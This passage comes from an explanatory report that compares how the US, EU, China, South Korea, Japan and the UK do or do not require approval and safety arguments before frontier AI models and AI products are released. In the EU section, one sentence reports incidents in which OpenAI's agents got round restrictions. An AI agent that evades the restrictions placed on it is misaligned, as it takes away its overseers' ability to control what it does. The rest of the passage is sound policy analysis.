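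The developer has broken all three laws by failing to follow its own framework. For a first violation in each state, it could pay at most $3 million in total, about 0.4% of its annual revenue. Each state's attorney general would have to sue to recover the money.

The company might have avoided even that by weakening its framework a week earlier. It could have replaced its commitment on safeguards with a promise to "consider" them, released the model, and published the new framework with a justification within the 30 days. The laws do not set a level of risk above which a framework becomes unlawful. An Illinois auditor might criticise the company's internal controls, but only after the release.

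State officials might seek a court order under other laws. California's attorney general, for example, can ask a court to stop unlawful business practices under the state's general unfair-competition law. That could work against a developer that had published no transparency report, but the developer could presumably get the order lifted by publishing one, even if the results in it were alarming. In New York and Illinois, a developer that had not filed its disclosure statement would be operating unlawfully. Illinois can charge $1,000 for each day without a filing, or $365,000 a year, and the developer can correct the violation by filing the form.

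The company faces other pressures besides fines. If it publishes bad test results, it could lose customers, and an injured person's lawyers could use the results to argue that it was negligent. Supporters of these laws can also point out that regulators do not yet know enough to judge frontier models well, and that standardised reports will help them learn. The California legislature said that it aimed for greater transparency and that safety would depend partly on developers taking due care. Under these laws, however, a company willing to accept bad publicity can still release the model.

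### What did the June 2026 executive order change?

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that sets up voluntary federal testing of the most capable models before release. The order asks for up to 30 days of access. An earlier draft had asked for 90, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* describes a process in which federal agencies develop classified tests for advanced cyber capabilities and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask the government whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", whom the company and the government choose together. Newsday (2026), carrying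 an Associated Press report, describes the period more simply as up to a month before public release.

The order creates no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models, according to a clause quoted in Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*. A president would normally need a statute to impose a licensing scheme on private companies anyway, because an executive order mainly directs federal agencies.

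Government testers may still find dangers that a developer missed, and a company that hopes for federal contracts may find it hard to decline testing. But the tests focus on cyber capabilities, and the developer does not have to argue that its model is safe. The scheme is also hard for outsiders to judge. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated 9 September, urged Trump to publish the framework and objected to a confidential process.

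On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is also voluntary, so ignoring it would not make a model's release unlawful.

### How did the government halt access to two Anthropic models?

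Ten days after the executive order, the government showed that it could interrupt a deployment without a licensing scheme. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic announced that it had received an export-control directive covering two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. *Anthropic Halts Foreign Accesss To Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (Ranasinghe, 2026) quotes the company's statement that the directive required it to suspend access "by any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

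The directive did not forbid Americans from using the models. But according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

The directive came from the Commerce Department, whose main authority over exports is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It is unclear which provision the department used, because the government had not made the directive public when Just Security published *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). Export rules can apply even inside the United States. Giving controlled technology to a foreign national in California can count as exporting it to that person's country, which would explain why the directive applied to Anthropic's own staff.

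Letting someone use a model over the internet may not be an export at all, because the user receives answers but never gets a copy of the weights. In earlier advice on cloud services, the department generally said that giving a customer remote use of software does not export it. Anthropic might have had an argument on this point. But the 2018 act also excludes most decisions made under it from the usual court review of agency action, so the company would have had few ways to challenge the directive quickly.

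According to Anthropic, the government cited "national security authorities" for its directive to suspend access to Fable 5. DefenseMirror's *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company thought the directive might result from a "misunderstanding" over security flaws in the model. Without the directive's text or a detailed government explanation, outsiders cannot tell whether officials had found a serious danger, had misread a test result or were worried about something else.

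The Commerce Department ended the halt on 30 June by terminating the export control directive, 18 days after it took effect, according to two Digital Policy Alert entries, *Commerce Department terminated export controls* (2026) and *United States government adopted export control directive* (2026). It is unclear why the department changed its decision. If Anthropic fixed a flaw, other developers would benefit from knowing what the flaw was and what evidence satisfied the government.

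The executive order's clause on licensing did not prevent any of this. Under the wording Taft quotes, nothing in that section may be read as authorising a mandatory licensing scheme. Such a clause limits what officials can do under the order but does not affect their powers under statutes.

There is a case for an emergency power like this, because officials may hold classified information about a threat, and a public hearing could take months while the model stayed in use. But export control is an odd tool for an unsafe model. It sorts users by nationality, although a model that helps an attacker is just as dangerous when the attacker is American. It also gave Anthropic no published standard to meet. A safety case might have helped the company persuade officials informally, but there was no known procedure for submitting one and no rule on how officials should weigh it.

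Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". That would be closer to authorisation in other industries. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises AI companies to consider whether they need controls to check users' nationality. Such controls might let a company keep serving Americans during a future halt, but they would not make the model safer.

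### The four questions in the United States

Developers generally don't need permission before deploying a frontier model in the United States. New York and Illinois will require large developers to file a disclosure statement, but neither state has to approve the model. Export controls can create an exception after release, as they did for Anthropic.

Nobody has to argue in full that the system is safe. A large developer must assess catastrophic risks under its own framework and summarise the results, but it can lawfully report a serious danger in that summary. If an attorney general sues, the state has to prove that the developer broke the law.

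The developer decides whether its safeguards are good enough. State officials can act against a developer whose documents are missing or misleading, and federal testers can examine a model if the developer agrees, but neither can block a release under these arrangements.

*What period must it cover?* The state laws name several periods, and each sets a timetable for paperwork:

| Period | What the developer must do |
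|---|---|
| Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. |
| Every year | Review the framework, and in Illinois hire an auditor and renew the disclosure statement. |
| Every two years | Renew the disclosure statement in New York. |
| Five years | Keep the unredacted version of any information it has redacted from a published document. |
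| As long as a model is deployed, plus five years | Keep the unredacted Illinois audit report. |

The record-keeping duty could last for decades if a model stayed in use, but it only requires the developer to keep records of past compliance. The annual review covers the company's general framework, and the company can complete it without reassessing a model released three years earlier. None of the three laws requires a developer to show that a model will be safe for even a month after release.

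## What does the EU AI Act require before and after release?

The EU AI Act requires companies to do more before release than the American state laws do, but most companies still don't need permission to release a system. The Act has two main tracks. One covers AI systems with "high-risk" uses, such as choosing whom to hire. The maker must check such a system against a list of legal requirements before selling it. The other track covers general-purpose models. Its strictest duties apply to developers of the most capable models, who must assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. A company that sells a hiring tool built on its own model may have to follow both tracks. Neither track requires anyone to show that a system will stay safe for a stated number of years.

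The rules for high-risk uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), came into force six days before the original start date. The new dates are fixed, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) warns companies not to count on another extension if the standards are late again.

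| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on practices such as social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on developers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The European Commission's power to enforce those duties |
| 2 August 2027 | The same duties for models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring |
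| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, toys and lifts |

### One recruitment tool, from design to market

A hypothetical company in Lyon is developing a program that ranks applicants for warehouse jobs, and it wants to launch in January 2028. It first has to work out whether the tool is high-risk. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use. The Act exempts some tools that do only a narrow procedural task, such as converting CVs to a standard format, but it never exempts a tool that profiles people. The tool would remain high-risk even if a human recruiter made the final decision, according to Legal 500's description of the Commission's draft guidelines.

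*Risk management.* Article 9 requires the company to run a risk-management process throughout the tool's lifecycle. The company must identify, estimate and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. For example, it might find that the tool marks people down for gaps in their work history, which would disadvantage mothers and people who have been ill. It must also consider foreseeable misuse, such as an employer using the warehouse tool to choose managers.

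The company has to test the tool before sale, against measures it has set in advance. For example, it might require the tool to shortlist women at no less than 95% of the rate for equally qualified men. If the first test gives 88%, the company has to change the tool and test again. The Act requires the remaining risk to be acceptable but does not set the 95% figure. The company judges what is acceptable, with help from technical standards once they exist.

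Article 15 requires the Lyon tool to be accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose, and to perform consistently throughout its lifecycle. If the tool keeps learning after sale, the company must also design it to guard against feedback loops. For example, if the tool favours men, recruiters will mostly hire men from its shortlists, and a tool that learns from those hires may then favour men even more.

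*Conformity assessment.* The company must then show that the tool meets the Act's requirements. For recruitment tools, it does this through a procedure called internal control, which involves no outside body. The European Commission's *Article 43* page sets out this procedure for almost all the high-risk uses on the Act's list. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* lists the steps. The company verifies its quality-management system, examines its technical documents, and checks that it designed the tool in line with them.

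Biometric systems, such as facial recognition, are the exception on that list. Their makers need an outside assessment if they have not fully applied the official standards or if no such standards exist. AI in regulated products follows the assessment procedure for the product, which often involves an outside body.

*Declaration and registration.* The company signs a declaration of conformity, puts the CE mark on the tool and registers it in an EU database. It can then start selling without waiting for an answer from any authority, so this is self-certification, much like the American system for cars. The Commission can later require outside assessment for recruitment tools, after considering how well internal control works and whether enough assessors are available.

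After sale, Article 72 requires post-market monitoring, which means the company must collect data on how the tool performs throughout its lifetime and check that it still meets the requirements. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan. If the company learns that the tool has led to a breach of discrimination law, it must generally report this as a serious incident within 15 days. It must also correct, disable, withdraw or recall a tool that no longer meets the requirements. A national authority can order these steps if the company fails to act.

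### When does a change require a new assessment?

A "substantial modification" to an AI system requires a new conformity assessment. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in its original assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

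If the Lyon company adapts its tool to predict which employees are likely to resign, the tool has a new purpose and needs a new assessment. It would probably also need one if the company replaced the underlying language model without having planned to, and the new model ranked older applicants less accurately. But if the original documents described monthly retraining on new applications and set limits on how far the rankings could shift, retraining within those limits would not require a new assessment.

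This exemption makes the company think ahead, because it has to describe future changes and their effects in the first assessment, but it also gives the company a reason to describe them as broadly as it can. With no outside body involved, an authority might not discover that a description was too broad until something had gone wrong.

The start date also gives the company a reason to launch early. If it launched in November 2027 instead of January 2028, the high-risk rules would not apply to the tool until the company significantly changed its design. It could sell the same version to new customers for years, because the amending regulation applies this exemption to each type and model of system, so only the date of the first sale matters. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, but a private employer could still be using the old tool after that. A company might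 put off a useful safety improvement because redesigning the tool would bring it under the high-risk rules.

### What must developers of the most capable models do?

The second track already applies. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer does not need a reply before releasing the model.

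Article 55 requires these developers to evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the models from cyberattack and physical theft, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Systemic risks include help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

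Article 55 leaves open how much testing is enough or how low a risk must be. Independent experts drafted a voluntary code of practice that fills in the detail, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter is for developers of models with systemic risk. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign.

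Each signatory writes a safety framework. The framework must define levels of risk in measurable terms, usually by what a model can do, and describe the safeguards for each level. The signatory also estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level it has reached so far. METR, a research group that tests AI models, has published a sample framework with a section on these timelines (METR, 2025).

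The frameworks that companies had already published were mostly weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" without a way to measure them. Vague limits are easy to meet, so a justification that relies on them does not prove much. The researchers acknowledge that low scores may be natural in a young field, and that a written policy may not reflect what a company does in practice.

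### What goes into a model report?

The code's commitments, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, require a signatory to decide "whether or not to proceed" before releasing a model. It may proceed only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, it must hold the model back, restrict it or add safeguards.

The signatory explains its decision in a Safety and Security Model Report, which it sends to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report describes the model, the tests and their results, the safeguards, and any evaluations by outsiders. In it, the signatory must also justify in detail why the systemic risks are acceptable, including the safety margins it has allowed, and list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

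Suppose a developer thinks that a model scoring above 60% on a test of practical virology could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. Its new model scores 40%. The developer expects better prompting and new software tools to add up to 12 points after release, so it treats the model as if it had scored 52% and concludes that the risk is acceptable. The 12 points are its safety margin, though a full margin would also allow for errors in the test and for users bypassing the safeguards.

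The report might say that the justification would no longer hold if a new prompting technique raised the model's score by more than 20 points, because that would put it above 60%. If a researcher published such a technique, the developer would have to reassess the model and update its report. This gives the AI Office a specific condition to check, unlike a general promise to "monitor emerging risks."

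The timing of an update depends on what prompted it:

- If the developer discovers a problem, it must update the report within a reasonable time.
- If it plans a change to the model that would undermine the justification, it must finish the new assessment and the update before releasing the change.
- For its most capable models, it must send an updated report at least every six months. It can skip this if the model has not changed, or if it will release a more capable one within a month.

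The first report is due by the time the developer places the model on the market. The AI Office can accept the full version up to 15 business days late from a developer acting in good faith, but the developer must still submit the justification on time.

### How close is the model report to a safety case?

The model report contains most of what a safety case does:

| Part of a safety case | In the model report |
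|---|---|
| Claim | The model's systemic risks are acceptable under the developer's own criteria. |
| Context | How the developer is releasing the model and how it expects people to use it. |
| Argument | A detailed written justification, with no required structure. |
| Evidence | Test results, risk estimates and reports from outside evaluators. |
| Assumptions | No separate list, though the failure conditions should reveal many of them. |

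The report has to reach a conclusion about a particular model, as a safety case does, whereas the documents that the American state laws require do not have to. Signatories must also normally have independent evaluators test the model, unless its safety is similar to that of a model already assessed or they cannot find a qualified evaluator.

The code does not require the developer to break its claim into smaller claims and link each one to evidence. In the virology example, the developer could give the 40% score and the 60% limit in its report without arguing that the test measures what an amateur would need to know. A reviewer might notice the gap anyway, but a diagram of the argument would make it more obvious. The report covers only systemic risks, so, like the American laws, it leaves out most harm that happens to one person at a time.

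The developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and, unlike in nuclear power, does not need a regulator to accept its reasoning before release. CSET still thinks the chapter goes far beyond what the industry was doing. This seems right, because before the code a developer could release a model without giving any regulator an argument for its safety.

### Can a developer avoid writing one?

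A company that chooses not to sign the code does not have to produce a model report. It must still comply with Article 55 and show the Commission that it does so by "alternative adequate means". In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that such a company compare its own measures with the code's and explain the differences, and warns that the company may receive more requests for information.

According to the preamble to the 2026 regulation, the code gives no presumption of conformity, so the Commission could still find that a signatory had broken Article 55. Signatories mainly gain a lighter administrative burden and a better idea of what the Commission expects.

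The legal duty is therefore to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the model report is one way for a company to show that it has done so. A company could presumably use test records and a risk register instead. In practice, the Commission would probably ask any developer of a very capable model why it thought the release was safe, and a company without a written answer would be in a difficult position.

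### What can the Commission do about a dangerous model?

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can:

- require documents and information from a developer;
- evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do it, including through access to the source code;
- require the developer to reduce a risk;
- restrict a model's availability, or have it withdrawn or recalled;
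- fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These fines are much larger than the American ones. The company in the earlier example, with $800 million in revenue, risked about $3 million across three states but would face up to $24 million in the EU.

The Commission used the first of these powers within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. According to Mondaq, some requests to developers covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. A request for information does not mean that the Commission has found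 a breach.

Officials took a harder line in September, after incidents in which OpenAI's agents got round restrictions. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). The Commission is also building secure facilities to test advanced models itself (etailment, *EU-Kommission*, 2026). By early December, it did not appear to have announced any fine, restriction or recall for a general-purpose model under the Act.

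The Act does not require developers to wait for the Commission to evaluate a model before they release it. A developer can release a model even if the AI Office has not read its model report, whereas the maker of a heart valve generally has to wait for the FDA's approval. Some accounts make the Commission's powers sound like a similar system of approval. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), for example, describes the Commission as able to evaluate models before release.

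The burden of proof also differs from that in a licensing system, where an applicant has to persuade the regulator that its product is safe. Under the Act, the Commission needs an evaluation that gives it serious and substantiated reasons for concern before it can order a safeguard against a systemic risk. It may have to gather this evidence while people are using the model. A recall also cannot retrieve copies of weights that the developer has already released.

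There are practical reasons for checking models after release. The Commission is still building its test facilities, and developers change their models so often that requiring approval for every version could cause long delays. The Commission can also learn from real use, which no test reproduces completely. These are good reasons to monitor models after release, but weaker reasons for having no approval stage at all, since some harms cannot be undone.

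The 2026 regulation gives the AI Office a small role before sale. The office is responsible for the outside assessment of certain high-risk systems that would need one anyway, mainly those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model or that form part of a very large online platform. A facial-recognition product that a developer built on its own model could qualify. The Commission must delegate these assessments to notified bodies, and the underlying model does not need approval.

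### How long is a "lifecycle"?

The Act never defines "lifecycle", though several of its duties depend on the term. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a general-purpose model's lifecycle as starting with its main training run and continuing through later versions the developer builds from that model. They do not appear to specify when the lifecycle ends. The duties probably continue for as long as the company keeps the system or model on the market, and perhaps longer if customers still use it.

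For high-risk systems, Article 13 comes closest to naming a period, because it requires the instructions for use to state the system's expected lifetime and the maintenance it needs. If the Lyon company wrote "five years", a strict authority might combine this with the duty to perform consistently throughout the lifecycle, and ask for evidence at launch that the tool would work properly in its fifth year. No court has considered this argument, since the rules do not apply yet.

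However, the argument seems weak because the company chooses the expected lifetime and could write "one year" instead. The Act also deals with later years mainly through monitoring and correction, which would be less necessary if the company had to prove everything at the start. The Lyon company could meet its duties by showing that the tool works in January 2028 and having a sound plan for finding out if it stops working.

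When a high-risk system needs a notified body's certificate, the certificate lasts at most four years for a use such as biometrics, or five for AI in a regulated product. The body must reassess the system before extending the certificate. This is similar to a periodic safety review, but the body does not have to predict, when it first issues the certificate, that the system will still be safe in year four.

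The longest fixed period is for keeping records. Providers of high-risk systems must keep their technical documents for ten years after placing a system on the market, and signatories to the code must keep their model documents for the same length of time. Like the American record-keeping duties, these do not require proof of future safety.

The code requires signatories to set safety margins that allow for improvements in a model's capabilities after the assessment, but it does not specify how many months or years of improvement to allow for. It specifies a period only for reviews of the framework. At least once a year, signatories must check whether their procedures are adequate for the way they expect to develop and release models over the next 12 months.

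## Do China, South Korea, Japan or the United Kingdom require permission?

Of these four countries, China comes closest to requiring permission for a general-purpose AI system. A company that wants to offer a new chatbot to the Chinese public has to file it with the internet regulator, which in practice can decline to accept the filing. But the regulator mostly checks what the chatbot says and what data the company trained it on. South Korea places safety duties on the largest models without requiring approval, and Japan and the UK have no general approval requirement for AI.

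| | China | South Korea | Japan | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is permission needed before release? | In practice yes, for new public chatbots | No | No | Not for AI in general |
| Who must argue that the system is safe? | Nobody, though the provider must report test results | Nobody, though some developers must report how they manage risk | Nobody | Nobody |
| Who judges, and can they refuse? | The internet regulator, which can in practice refuse | The science ministry, which can only order corrections | Nobody | Existing regulators, mostly after release |
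| What period must the argument cover? | None | None | None | None |

### How does a company file a chatbot in China?

China's main rules on generative AI date from 2023 and are translated into English in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). They cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, and exempt companies that use a model only internally. Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for any service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". A chatbot that discusses the news with millions of people would qualify.

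Suppose a company in Chengdu has trained its own model and wants to launch a travel chatbot. The process is roughly as follows:

1. The company tests its training data, model and safeguards, and writes up the results as a security assessment.
2. It submits the assessment to the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator.
3. The local office forwards the application to the central CAC for final approval, according to Briefly's *Thousands of Companies Are Driving China's AI Boom*. Only then does the chatbot appear on the public register.
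4. The company also files details of its algorithm under separate rules from 2022. Asia Growth Partners, a consultancy, gives the deadline as ten working days from launch.

If the company built its chatbot on a model that another firm had already filed, it could register with the local office through a simpler procedure. DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot are among the filed services, according to Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025). By the end of 2025, 748 services had completed the national filing and local offices had registered another 435 applications, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). More than half of the national filings came in 2025.

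### Can the Chinese regulator refuse?

Article 17 does not require a company to wait for an answer before launching a service. An earlier version, AGORA's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, would have required companies to submit the assessment before offering any service to the public. The final text dropped the word "before" and limited the duty to services that can influence public opinion.

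Two scholars quoted in ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* disagree about how closely registration in China resembles licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang reports that, according to lawyers, many companies now only have to register their assessments with local offices and do not need a licence. Matt Sheehan writes that regulators made registration more like licensing by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety and security.

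Sheehan's account seems closer to what the Chengdu company would face, because the company's new model needs final approval from the central CAC. Zhang's account may fit applications built on models that are already registered. For a new public chatbot, the filing is therefore an authorisation in practice, though it is not called a licence in the 2023 rules.

If the company launched without filing, regulators could order it to correct the violation, and could suspend the service if it refused or the case was serious. The CAC can ask other agencies to take "technical measures" against foreign services that break the rules, which presumably include blocking access.

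### What does the company have to test?

A national standard in force since November 2025 sets out the tests. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) is an English translation of it. The standard lists 31 risks, of which 17 concern discrimination and political or otherwise prohibited content. Another 12 concern commercial violations, such as copyright infringement, and harm to other people's rights, including their health and privacy. The other two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical information.

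| What the company tests | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data, before and after collection | A random sample | No more than 5% illegal or harmful content |
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers, checked by people | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
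| The model's answers, checked by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions it should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions it should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

The last test stops a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses to answer anything sensitive. Its questions must cover subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, as well as gender and health.

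The standard's main text sets the 5% limit for data sources and the 90% pass rate for answers. The other figures come from an appendix marked "for reference", so the regulator may accept other methods. CSET's editor doubts that the regulator can enforce the stricter requirements, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and often release new models.

An average pass rate can also hide a serious fault. The company must draw its test questions from a bank of at least 2,000, of which only 20 must concern danger to physical or mental health. A random sample of 1,000 would then contain about ten such questions. If the travel chatbot gave dangerous advice in all ten and answered the rest acceptably, it would score 99%. The regulator might still notice the ten bad answers and object, but the pass-rate rule would not require it to.

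### Is this permission based on safety?

The Chinese filing is mainly about content and data. ChinaTalk's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* describes the training data process as focused on content control. None of the 31 risks specifically covers loss of control over a model or help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, although instructions for making a weapon could fall under the general ban on illegal content.

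In a safety case, the Chengdu company would also have to justify accepting up to one bad answer in ten. The standard takes a small step in this direction by asking companies to demonstrate that using AI in each intended field is necessary, suitable and safe. But it doesn't require a structured argument, and its pass rates are the same for a travel chatbot as for one that answers medical questions.

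Some experts in China want stricter checks for the most serious risks. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report co-led by Zeng Yi of Renmin University, recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. It also recommends setting capability thresholds in advance. These measures would be closer to the EU's model reports than to China's current filing tests.

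Separate ethics rules come closer to a safety review. According to Han Kun (2026), a Chinese law firm, they require a second review by experts for three kinds of AI work, including highly autonomous decision-making in safety-critical settings. A provider that has completed a filing that included an ethics review can skip the second review. The rules may therefore matter more for industrial systems than for public chatbots.

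### What must the company redo after a change?

The standard requires the Chengdu company to repeat its in-house safety assessment after any "important" update to the model, but it does not define "important". A new base model would surely count, while a small correction to the chatbot's hotel listings probably would not. An assessor only has to check that the company has a procedure for updates and a record of each reassessment.

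The company also has to keep its tests current. The reference methods call for it to update its question banks every month and its list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords every week. These updates help the company catch new slang or a new political controversy, but making them does not require predicting how the chatbot will behave in later years.

### What do the July 2026 rules on AI companions add?

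China's rules on human-like interaction services took effect on 15 July, according to *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (Chen, 2026). They apply to services that imitate a human personality to provide continuing emotional interaction. The company's chatbot would come under them if it had a name and a personality and asked users every evening how they felt. The rules exclude customer service, work assistants and educational tools that do not provide such interaction.

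The company must carry out a safety assessment and send it to the provincial CAC office in any of these situations:

- it launches the service or adds human-like features to an existing one;
- new technology changes the service significantly;
- the service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users;
- a risk to national security or the public interest appears.

The regulator can also ask for an assessment at any other time.

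The assessment covers matters such as training data, protection of children, complaints, and how the company responds when a user is in crisis. It also covers how many people use the service and for how long. The company will know little about usage at launch, so the assessment at 100,000 monthly users should be more informative.

It is not entirely clear whether companies must complete the launch assessment before a service launches. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) says the assessment is due before launch, but Article 22 only requires it "when" the service launches, according to City-Yuwa's Japanese translation (2026). The difference matters less in practice because app stores must check an app's assessment and filing, and refuse to list the app if it breaks the rules.

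The provincial office reviews the reports once a year. If a company skipped an assessment, the office can order it to do one and can inspect the company's premises. The fines specific to these rules are small, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) when the violation has harmed someone's life or health. An order to shut down the service would usually cost the company far more.

These rules forbid companies to encourage emotional dependence, a harm that can develop slowly. Companies must remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use, and may not offer virtual partners or relatives to children. But they don't have to study how five years with an AI companion affects a person. The rules also impose safety duties over the service's "whole lifecycle", from deployment to shutdown, but companies don't have to show at launch that the service will remain safe.

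### What does South Korea's AI Basic Act require?

South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force on 22 January 2026. Its strictest safety duties apply to systems trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold as in the American state laws. For these duties to apply, a system must also meet other conditions in the government's decree, including that it uses the most advanced technology and could seriously affect people's lives or basic rights.

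The developer of such a system must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout its lifecycle. It must also have a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report on all this to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The ministry does not have to accept the report before the developer releases the system.

The act also has rules for "high-impact" AI, which includes systems used in hiring, loan decisions, health care and drinking-water supply. A company must first check whether its system is high-impact, and can ask the ministry to confirm. If a bank's loan-scoring tool qualifies, the company must manage its risks, protect users, arrange human oversight, keep records and be able to explain the tool's decisions as far as technically feasible. The act encourages companies to assess the effects on people's rights and obtain outside certification in advance, but does not make either a condition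 of release.

The ministry can investigate suspected violations and order a company to stop or correct them. A company can face a fine of up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000) for ignoring such an order, failing to tell users that they are dealing with AI, or failing to appoint a required local representative. Breaking the safety duties can lead to a fine only if the company then ignores an order. The government promised not to impose fines for at least a year after the act took effect, so companies should not face any before late January 2027.

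### Does Japan require approval?

Japan's AI Promotion Act, passed in May 2025, has no approval procedure and no fines. It set up an AI strategy headquarters led by the prime minister and requires the government to produce a national AI plan. Companies must try to use AI responsibly and must cooperate with government policy. The government can study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and then give companies guidance or advice.

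The act therefore does not require developers to submit tests or a safety argument before releasing a frontier model in Japan. Japan can revise its guidance faster than a statute, which is useful while the technology is changing. But the act gives officials no way to enforce that guidance, so they would have to use other laws, such as those on personal data or copyright.

### Does the United Kingdom have a frontier-AI law?

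The UK has no general AI statute. In 2023 the government set out five principles, including safety, fairness and accountability, for existing regulators to apply in their own fields. For example, the Information Commissioner's Office regulates how AI systems use personal data, and the Financial Conduct Authority supervises banks that use AI. Some products, including cars and medical devices, need approval under laws specific to them, but a general-purpose chatbot doesn't.

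The UK government's AI Security Institute tests frontier models, but companies can decline to take part. Google DeepMind did not give the institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before releasing the model in 2025. The institute may persuade a developer to fix a serious danger it finds, but it has no legal power to delay the release.

In July 2024 the UK government announced that it would seek to legislate on the most powerful AI models. It has not introduced a bill, and its AI update of 7 September 2026 lists none. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. The government does not have to follow this advice, and a new regulator could block a release only if Parliament gave it that power.

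### Does any other country require approval?

Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, appears to require permission for some systems. The prime minister can list high-risk systems that need a certificate from an outside body before use. As with the EU's certificates for biometric systems, the requirement depends on how people will use the system, and it does not apply to every powerful general-purpose model.

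## Which AI products need approval, and on what proof?

Driverless vehicles and medical AI are the main AI products that may need a public body's approval before anyone can use them. In the EU, an authority must approve the design of a driverless car before it goes on sale, and new international rules make a safety case part of the application. The United States doesn't require federal approval for driverless cars, but it requires clearance for most AI that analyses medical scans. England's National Health Service (NHS) has its own safety-case standards for software, which don't require a regulator's approval. Nearly all of these laws require evidence about the version that the maker wants to release now. For later years, they require the maker to monitor the product and revise its argument that the product is safe.

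### What goes into the safety case for a driverless vehicle?

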